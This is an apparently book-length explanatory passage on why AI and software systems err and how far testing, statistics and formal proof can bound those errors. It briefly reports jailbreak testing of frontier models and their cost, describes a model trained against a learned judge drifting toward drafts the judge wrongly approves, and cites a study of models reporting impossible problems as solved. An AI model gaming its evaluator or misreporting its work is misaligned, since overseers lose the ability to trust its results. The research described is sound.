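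Xu and colleagues infer from the theorem that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control. That may be good advice, but it does not follow from the proof, because the truth that a given model gets wrong may be one that nobody will ever ask about. They acknowledge that their theorem does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power, which include most of the errors that users complain about. They also say it does not apply to a model that gets information about f from a source other than examples, such as a database or a symbolic reasoning tool. Others have read the result more broadly. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a reason to manage hallucination instead of trying to eliminate it.

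### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it. They construct a single truth about which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. No program can compute that truth, since the program would itself be a model that never errs. They object that a count of failing questions does not show how often those questions come up. Suppose users ask about the number 1 with probability 1/2, about 2 with probability 1/4, about 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that fails on every number above 20 fails on infinitely many inputs, yet its error rate is below one in a million.

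They then prove that a suitable training procedure can bring the error rate below any chosen level, with any chosen confidence, for every possible truth and every distribution of questions. This requires enough training examples with correct answers, drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions in use. The procedure in the proof memorises its examples and returns an empty reply to every other question. It works because all the reasonably common short questions eventually appear in the data, and very long questions are rare.

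The formula from Suzuki and colleagues requires an impractical amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions that almost never exceed ten characters, it requires more than 10^19 examples for an error rate of 1%. They also show that no procedure can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions. They use memorising to argue that if a model errs too often in practice, the cause must be its data or its algorithm rather than the diagonal argument, and they do not recommend it as a method. Panigrahi and colleagues similarly found that, in their model of language generation, some collections of languages force a generator to err infinitely often but allow its share of errors to shrink to zero.

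Whether a tiny error rate is acceptable depends on the application, as Suzuki and colleagues say. They cite Shannon's source coding theorem, which shows that a compressor can save space on long messages if it accepts a negligible risk of losing one. Engineers who build communication systems often accept that risk, but users of zlib do not. The theorem about the AI-written version of zlib applies to all files, including improbable ones.

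### No perfect judge of programs

Computability theory applies more directly to software through a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. Being a correct decompressor is one such property.

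The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H always solved it. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs for ever if H's output is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's output states, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as supposed. This is the same argument as the diagonal table, with programs in place of both the models and the questions.

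Now suppose that a program J could recognise correct decompressors, and let C be a correct decompressor. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like C. If P stops, the new program is a correct decompressor. If P does not stop, the new program never opens any file. J's output for the new program would therefore solve the halting problem, so J cannot exist either. The same construction works for any other property that a program lacks if it never produces output. If a program that never produces output has the property, the construction works for the opposite property.

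So no procedure for judging arbitrary programs can always stop, always answer yes or no, and never be wrong. A language model that reads a program and always gives a verdict must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would turn it into the kind of procedure that cannot exist. A sound verifier that always stops must sometimes report "unknown". Testing a program on every possible file will eventually reveal whether it restores some file wrongly, provided that a slow run on one file does not hold up the rest, but the testing will never end if the program is correct.

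Formal methods therefore have the same limit as learned judges, but the consequences differ. Every sound verifier that always stops will fail to approve some correct programs. If a model is writing the code, the model only has to write another draft when this happens. A learned judge, however, may approve a wrong program.

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but a programmer can make verification easier by writing a program in a form that suits the verifier and supplying a proof. A step-by-step check of a finished proof always terminates. The AI-written zlib could therefore have a proof of correctness even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a correct decompressor.

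The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, a judge could in principle follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier memory state, which would prove it was in an endless loop. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states, so this is impractical. The theorem does not rule out an exact check of the runway detector, because an ordinary image network performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps on each image and always stops. Such a check is possible in principle, but the obstacles are the missing specification and the computing time.

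### When somebody chooses the input

The reply by Suzuki and colleagues relies on failing inputs being improbable, which is reassuring only if nobody is choosing the inputs. Suppose the runway detector errs on one image in a million. If an attacker can find a failing scene and reproduce it in front of the camera, the detector will fail every time. In the terms of the previous section, the attacker has changed the distribution of inputs and raised the error rate by a factor of a million. The attacker needs only one failing scene, although better average accuracy makes such scenes harder to find.

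Researchers usually study a weaker attacker, who starts from an ordinary input and may change it only slightly. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way so that the system gets it wrong, often with no difference that a person would notice. For a network N and correct answers f, the error rate against such an attacker is

adversarial error rate = Pr[some x′ within distance ε of x has N(x′) ≠ f(x′)]

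Here x is a random input and ε is the largest change the attacker can make. If ε is zero, this is the ordinary error rate. If ε is larger, the error rate can be much higher. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker can often reduce a model with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

A statement proved for all inputs holds even when an attacker chooses them, but it has to cover everything the attacker can send. The round-trip theorem for zlib covers only files that the library itself has compressed, while programs that open files from the internet also receive damaged or malicious files that no compressor produced. The specification for a decompressor in such a program must also define how to handle invalid files.

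### Why errors may lie close to everything

In 2018 two groups used geometry to argue that adversarial examples might be unavoidable. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input was a list of 500 numbers, the coordinates of a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network had to report which sphere the point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a deliberate search found points on the spheres that it got wrong. On average, a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

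The explanation lies in the shape of high-dimensional spheres. Suppose the network errs on 1% of the inner sphere. To keep those errors as far as possible from everything else, gather them in a cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface extends only 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions it extends 84 degrees, almost to the equator, and about 95% of the surface lies within 5 degrees of the equator. A typical point is therefore only about 6 degrees from an error. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer still, on average. The resulting bound is approximately

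average distance to the nearest error ≤ z/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. For 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21, and one in a billion gives 0.27.

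The bound applies only to models that make errors, and this task can be solved without any. A two-line program that measures the distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 is always right. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose form suits the task, and with unlimited data it learned a perfect solution. With a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, even though most of the 500 coefficients that determine its boundary were outside the correct range. When they started this network at a perfect solution and trained it further, its average loss (the measure that training minimises) fell, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

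Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that does not start from an error rate. They place images in a cube with one dimension per pixel and pixel values from 0 to 1. Take any class of images to whose label the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The other labels then cover at least half, and in many dimensions nearly every point of a cube is close to any set that large. For a random image of the class,

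Pr[misclassified, or within ε of a point with another label] ≥ 1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the class were evenly spread, U would be 1, and at least 99.97% of its images would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an image given another label. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, changing every pixel by 1% of its range moves the image a distance of 1.

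Real images are not spread evenly over the cube, since pixel values chosen evenly at random look like static. Suppose the images of a class occupy one part in 2^10,000 of the cube, as they might if the rest of the picture narrowed each pixel to half its range. U is then at least 2^10,000, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 33, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by a third of its full range. A change that large could easily remove the deer from the picture. The theorem counts every change of label, even when the new label is correct because the altered image shows something else.

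### How much the geometry explains

Shafahi and colleagues called the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. They also showed that adding dimensions does not by itself increase vulnerability. Replacing every pixel of an image with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions, but the unavoidable vulnerability stays the same in proportion to the image. A classifier that can answer "don't know" may also escape the theorem, although an attacker could then push images into that category.

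*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured how far the geometric argument applies to real images. It used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255. The researchers looked for a set of images that could serve as a classifier's errors while having as few other images as possible within reach of such changes. One such set contained 14% of the images, and 29% were in it or within reach of it. A leading network of the time had an ordinary error rate of 13% and an adversarial error rate of 53%, so geometry did not account for most of the difference between its two error rates. The paper did not show, however, that any training procedure could produce a network that errs on exactly that set.

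In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has almost all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If every class is concentrated like this and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, although the proof does not show how to train one. Pal and colleagues take the robustness of human vision as a sign that natural images are concentrated enough. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The bound does show that a classifier can have a low error rate and still have errors close to almost every input, and the experiment with the spheres produced such a network.

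### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Networks have become more robust, but the robust ones are less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained to resist small changes with ordinary ones. The most robust network for CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under a standard set of attacks, again with changes of at most 8 steps. The best ordinary network reached 99.5% on unaltered images. Some of that difference comes from the networks' designs, but robust networks were still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. A runway detector trained in this way might therefore miss more obstacles when nobody is attacking it.

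The most robust network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images and 24.7% of attacked ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set of errors that grew from 5.9% to 18.1% under changes of the same size, so the gap between trained networks and the geometric estimate has narrowed considerably since 2019. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however large networks become. It estimates that human accuracy would also level off near 90% because some altered images no longer match their labels, which means that some of the remaining "errors" are faults in the test.

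Language models are harder to assess because users can type anything, and "a small change" has no obvious meaning for a request. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks against them faces problems that are less clearly defined than the image problems and harder to solve and evaluate. Much of the testing concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system they examined. Computer Weekly reported that the time the testers needed had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

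Some models have since become expensive to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. FAR.AI found no general jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, but jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. These figures measure the cost of known attacks and do not rule out a cheaper one that nobody has tried.

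Inputs can also exploit a system's errors when nobody intends harm. Suppose a developer trains a model to write a decompressor and rewards it when a learned judge approves a draft. Training then favours drafts the judge wrongly accepts as much as correct ones. The judge may have been right about 99% of ordinary programs, but that rate does not apply to drafts from a model trained to win its approval. A sound verifier would avoid this problem because it never approves an incorrect draft.

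## How small an error rate testing can show, and how errors add up

The previous sections treated error rates such as one in a million as known. In practice somebody has to measure them, which takes a very large number of trials when the rate is small, even if nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose the runway detector classifies n test images and makes no errors. If its true error rate is p, and the images are independent draws from the distribution it will meet in use, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. An engineer who wants 95% confidence rules out every p for which that probability is below 5%. The largest rate that remains satisfies

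(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors on n test images, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So three hundred images without an error show that the rate is below about 1%, and three million show that it is below one in a million. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. A single error in the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineer needs over 50% more images to support the same claim.

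The trials must be independent, which is a problem for video. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, but successive pictures of the same runway are nearly identical, so an hour of video may amount to only a few independent trials. Testers must also know the right answer for every image. The rule also works for hours of operation. If a system fails at a constant rate, T hours without a failure give an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour.

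### A billion hours of flight

The best-known numerical target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

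In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would run before the first failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its failures are ten billion hours apart on average. The expected wait for a failure is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

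Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10^15 per input to meet the target. If the trend continued, the program would reach that probability after 23 repairs, but the last of those 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

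Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the ones that cause frequent failures usually appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

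Testing can show much lower rates when a system handles few inputs in use and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. The file decompressor is even easier to test. If 1,000 computers each compress and restore 1,000 small files a second, three billion tests take 50 minutes. Comparing each restored file with its original shows whether the output is right. If no errors appear and the test files resemble the ones users will compress, the error rate is below one in a billion files.

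A simulator can produce runway images quickly too, but the engineers then need evidence that the network responds to simulated deer and fog much as it would to real ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. As a result, they said, other doubts had become more important, such as whether the program that judges the test results is correct. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per use, since the limit depends on the system and the money available.

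### What prior evidence adds

The rule of three does not give the probability that a system is safe. It says only that a system with a higher error rate would probably have failed the test. To get a probability, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines the test result with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge,

Pr[no failure in the next t hours, after t₀ hours without one] = t₀/(t₀ + t)

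After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. For a 50% chance of a billion more, the observer must already have seen a billion hours without a failure.

An observer with relevant experience can start with a stronger belief that the system is reliable. In one simple version of the mathematics, this belief counts as b extra hours without a failure, so b + t₀ replaces t₀ in the formula. If an engineer needs a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000 hours, prior evidence would have to supply the other 999,000, and the test would add almost nothing.

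That evidence might come from a development method with a good record. If all n products of a method have met their targets, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for an observer who knew nothing beforehand. After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. The formula also applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

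Their 2011 article describes a different use of prior evidence. Careful development and static checks aim to remove every fault, so they are better evidence that a program is perfect than that it fails at some particular low rate. If engineers have good grounds to be 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, the chance that it never fails dangerously is at least 90%, however long it runs. Under the formula for an ignorant observer, that chance falls towards zero the longer the program runs. The argument works for the decompressor but helps little with the runway detector, since Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect learned model of a real task exists.

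Strong prior beliefs can also be wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told a workshop that expensive analyses are often mistaken when they find accidents to be as improbable as regulators require. Strigini did not attribute these mistakes to bad intent.

### What driverless miles can show

Driverless cars have produced far more operating experience than any laboratory test. Waymo, an American operator, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. In the United States, police record a crash about once every half a million miles, so human drivers would have about 200 crashes over that distance. A count of 200 gives the crash rate to within about 14%, which is easily precise enough to show whether a driverless fleet crashes half as often.

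Deaths are much harder to measure. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet that had driven 100 million miles without a death could claim with 95% confidence only that its rate was below 3 per 100 million. It would need 250 million miles without a death to lower that bound to the human rate. If the fleet were only 20% safer than human drivers, some deaths would occur, and establishing the difference would take roughly five billion miles.

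At an assumed average speed of 25 miles an hour, the 100 million miles took four million hours. For any kind of failure that never occurred in that time, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.75 per million hours, which is 750 times the rate aviation allows. With ten times the mileage and still no such failure, the bound would be 75 times the aviation rate.

These calculations also assume that the system stays the same, but operators update their software, so miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. A crash count without mileage is even less useful. The National Academies report that companies have filed more than 3,000 crash reports on self-driving vehicles since American regulators began requiring them in 2021, but that number alone isn't enough to calculate a crash rate.

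### Conformal prediction

Bensalem and colleagues argue that builders of learned components should aim for provable statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction, a widely used method for this, turns a network's single answer into a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

Suppose the runway detector gives each image a probability for each of two reports, "obstacle" and "clear". A report's score is one minus its probability. The engineers take 999 new images whose correct reports are known, called the calibration set, and compute the score of the correct report for each. They use the 990th smallest score as a threshold. For each later image, the system outputs every report whose score is no higher than the threshold. The output may be "clear", "obstacle", both or neither.

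The guarantee follows from counting. If the next image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. In at least 990 of those places it does not exceed the threshold, so the output contains the right answer with probability at least 99%. In general, with n calibration images and an allowed miss rate of α,

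Pr[the output contains the right answer] ≥ 1 − α

when the threshold is the k-th smallest score and k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof needs no assumption about the network, which may be very bad. A bad network will simply output "both" more often, and this amounts to abstaining. The one assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the n + 1 images is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. A move to a foggier airport does not, and neither does an attacker who chooses the image.

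The 99% guarantee is an average over all images. If 1% of them are foggy, the system could miss the right answer on every foggy image and still meet the guarantee, as long as it missed on no others. The engineers can calibrate separately for fog, but only if they think of it first and collect enough foggy images. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration images, the coverage with a particular set is typically about 0.3 percentage points above or below 99%.

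Even when the guarantee holds, more than 1% of the definite answers can be wrong. Suppose the system outputs "both" for 80% of images and a single report for the other 20%. Only a single report can be a miss, so if 1% of all images are misses, 5% of the single reports are wrong.

Conformal prediction still needs many trials. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), the method has no usable threshold and must always output both reports. A miss rate of one in a billion therefore takes about a billion labelled calibration images, the same order of magnitude as the rule of three requires.

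### A thousand modules

All these methods measure one component or one complete system. A large program has many parts, and if any of them is wrong the whole may be wrong. Meyer repeats a calculation that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1970. If a program has N modules and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole is correct with probability p^N. For p = 99.9%, a program with 1,000 modules is correct with probability

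0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

With 5,000 modules, the probability that the program has no faults is below 1%. To be 99% sure that a program with 1,000 modules has none, its builders would need to reduce the chance of a fault in each module to about one in 100,000.

Meyer uses the calculation to argue against code from language models. The result assumes that the modules' faults are independent. If a single misunderstanding caused all the faults, the modules would be right or wrong together, and the whole system would be correct with probability 99.9%. If no two modules were ever wrong at the same time, the probability could be as low as zero. The calculation also leaves out any checking after the modules are written, which can change the result completely.

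### A million steps without an error

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that carries out a long task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model with a persistent error rate could finish such a task perfectly in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then dropped to zero.

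The system makes a separate call to the model for each move, giving it only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the call for the next move. For each move, the system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it, because the researchers had noticed that such replies often came from confused reasoning.

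Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, that the errors are independent, and that all wrong replies to a question agree with each other, which is the worst case for voting. The probability that all s steps are right is then

Pr[no errors] = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per reply, which is roughly what the researchers observed for short replies, the required lead makes an enormous difference:

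| Required lead k | Error rate per step after voting | Probability that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in a thousand | about 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain affordable. With k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

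This shows that errors in single steps need not ruin a long task. By the rule of three, about a million correct steps imply an error rate after voting below one in 350,000, if the steps count as independent trials. The evidence about complete runs is weaker because there was only one. It succeeded, which by the same reasoning shows only that the probability of success is at least 5%. Any much higher estimate depends on the formula and its assumptions.

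Some of those assumptions suit the puzzle well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The steps were small and all alike, and the correct move at each one was known in advance, which made the error rate easy to estimate. Most importantly, the right answer has to be more probable than any wrong one at every step. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer at even one step, more votes make failure more certain. Meyerson and colleagues say that a single unusually hard step can cause the whole process to fail, and that how to divide other tasks into suitable steps is an open problem.

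They also checked whether errors were independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. In the full run, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. When the system kept long and repaired replies, this happened on many more. Discarding these replies removed some of the shared errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

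The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, and they chose the puzzle only to test performance on long tasks. The decompressor does not depend on voting either, because one correct draft is enough if a sound verifier checks the drafts.

### Three voters and a shared mistake

Aircraft designers have long used voting to protect against broken hardware, and it is tempting to do the same with runway detectors. Take three detectors, each with an error rate of 1%, and accept the majority's report. There are only two possible reports, so two detectors that are wrong always agree. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

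3 · 0.01² − 2 · 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

That is about 34 times better than a single detector. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's errors have a common cause, such as glare that blinds all the cameras. On 0.1% of images all three are wrong together. On the rest, each errs independently with probability 0.9%, which keeps its total at 1%. The vote is then wrong with probability

0.001 + 0.999 · (3 · 0.009² − 2 · 0.009³) ≈ 0.12%

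The error rate is four times higher than it would be if the errors were independent, and the shared mistakes account for most of it. Adding more detectors of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 0.1%.

In software the same idea is called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system takes a vote. Butler and Finelli showed that the case for it depends heavily on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second, the system would fail about once per 100 million hours if the failures were independent. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

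Testing can't settle which figure is right. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. To confirm that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to observe the complete system for as long as they would if it had no voting.

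In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson carried out the best-known experiment on whether different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that the 27 versions, each run on a million inputs, had an average failure rate of 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 170 inputs at most. The actual number was much larger, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence. Other researchers later found similar results. According to Littlewood and Strigini, using different versions does make a system more reliable, but by much less than if they failed independently.

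Similar mistakes by different teams are one cause. Littlewood and Strigini describe another, which is that some inputs are harder than others, and it applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose that 2% of runway images are hard, and that each detector is wrong on half of the hard images and never wrong on the rest. Each has an error rate of 1%, as before. If the three detectors err independently on the hard images, the majority is also wrong on half of them. The vote's error rate is therefore 1%, the same as a single detector's. If each detector were wrong on more than half of the hard images, the vote would do worse than any one of them.

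A deer hidden behind a rise is an extreme case, since every network that uses the same camera receives an image of a clear runway. Adding a different sensor, such as radar, would help more than adding another network, because situations that are hard for a camera may not be hard for radar.

### Errors that language models share

In recent tests, language models that accept images failed on many of the same questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 2,876 questions about pictures. No model answered 461 of the questions, or 16%, correctly in any run. If the models failed independently and equally often, each would have to fail about 80% of the questions in all three runs to produce this result. Yet the best model scored 50% even on visual reasoning, which was among the six abilities that were hardest for the models. Some of the shared failures could come from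 faulty questions, but a vote among the eight models could not have produced a right answer to any of the 461. The count excludes GPT-6 Astra, which was released during the study.

Models from different companies also have similar weaknesses. *TuringSpace* (2026) measured success on interactive spatial puzzles, where the best model solved 74% and people solved 94%. It also examined 380 failures by the three strongest models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and traced 57% of them to errors of perception. Perception still accounted for 85 of 129 failures in tasks that gave the model a new screenshot after every action, so being able to look again did not remove the problem. This is evidence that the models make similar kinds of error, but it does not show how often all three failed on the same puzzle.

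### Reliability in late 2026

Most published scores come from a single try at each question, and by that measure progress has been rapid. The National Academies note that the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from 26% to under 3% with deep learning. But a single try doesn't show whether a model would be right every time. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) repeated its tests on two related models. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems at one level of difficulty in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. Even so, 25 problems is a small sample. By the rule of three, Astra's perfect record shows only that it fails on fewer than about 12% of such problems.

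*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that Google researchers built to measure consistency. It uses 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

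The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best score was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's score for succeeding at least once and its score for succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

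Compounding alone can produce a drop of this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A model may well repeat a perception error whenever it is given the same picture, in which case repeated tries and voting would not remove the error.

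These percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the benchmark is deliberately hard for models. They also tested general-purpose models, and a network trained only to detect obstacles on runways might do better or worse. The benchmark's size also limits how low an error rate it can show. A model that answered all 544 questions correctly would have shown an error rate below about 0.55% on questions of the same kind, assuming the four questions in each family counted as independent.

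## What a formal proof guarantees and what it takes on trust

Testing needs twice as many trials to halve the bound on an error rate. A proof can rule out errors on infinitely many inputs with a page of reasoning, if its assumptions are true. Binary search, the standard way to find an item in a sorted list, is short enough to serve as an example.

### Proving a binary search correct

A quiz in Communications of the ACM gives readers several versions of binary search that look right but are not. One failing case is enough to refute each. For version 6, readers must do something harder and find an argument that it is correct.

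Here is a simplified version of the Java code in Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006). It searches a list a, whose n items have positions 0 to n − 1, for a given key.

```
low = 0
high = n − 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:        low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:   high = mid − 1
    else:                   return mid
return "absent"
```

The variables low and high mark the range of positions where the key could still be. On each pass, the program looks at the middle item and drops the part of the range that cannot contain the key. In the list 2, 5, 8, 12, 20, a search for 12 looks first at the 8 in position 2, moves low to position 3, and finds the 12 there.

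The specification has two parts. The precondition states what must be true before the program starts, here that the list is in ascending order. The postcondition states what must be true when the program finishes. Here it requires that if the program returns a position, the key is at that position, and if it returns "absent", the key is not in the list.

The loop can run any number of times, so the proof cannot cover each pass separately. Instead, it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. The invariant here is that if the key is in the list, it is at a position from low to high.

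This is true at the start because the range covers the whole list. Suppose it is true before some later pass. The midpoint lies between low and high. If the item there is smaller than the key, so is every item to its left, because the list is sorted. Moving low to mid + 1 therefore discards only positions that cannot hold the key. The same reasoning applies in the other direction if the item is larger. If it is neither smaller nor larger, it equals the key, and the program returns the right position. If the range becomes empty, the invariant implies that the key is not in the list, so "absent" is right. The loop also ends, because every pass that does not return removes at least one position from the range.

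The argument holds for every sorted list and every key, regardless of how the inputs are distributed, but it does not cover unsorted lists. If the program searches 8, 2, 5 for the number 8, it checks the 2, then the 5, and returns "absent". This does not contradict the proof, because the caller broke the precondition that the list be sorted.

Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. A proof checker would require a reason for every step above, including the claim that the midpoint lies between low and high.

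### A midpoint below zero

For ordinary whole numbers the claim is easy to prove, because an average lies between the two numbers and rounding it down cannot take it below the smaller one. But a standard Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the sum of two such integers is larger than that, the computed result is the sum minus 2³², which is negative.

Suppose the list has 1.5 billion items and the key is in the right-hand half. On the second pass, low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999. Their sum should be 2,249,999,999, but the computer gets −2,044,967,297 and then a midpoint of −1,022,483,648. No item has that position, so a Java program stops with an error, and a C program may behave unpredictably.

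In his book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley had proved that a binary search with this midpoint was correct, and had tested it. Bloch reported that the bug went unnoticed there for two decades. Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same bug for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program.

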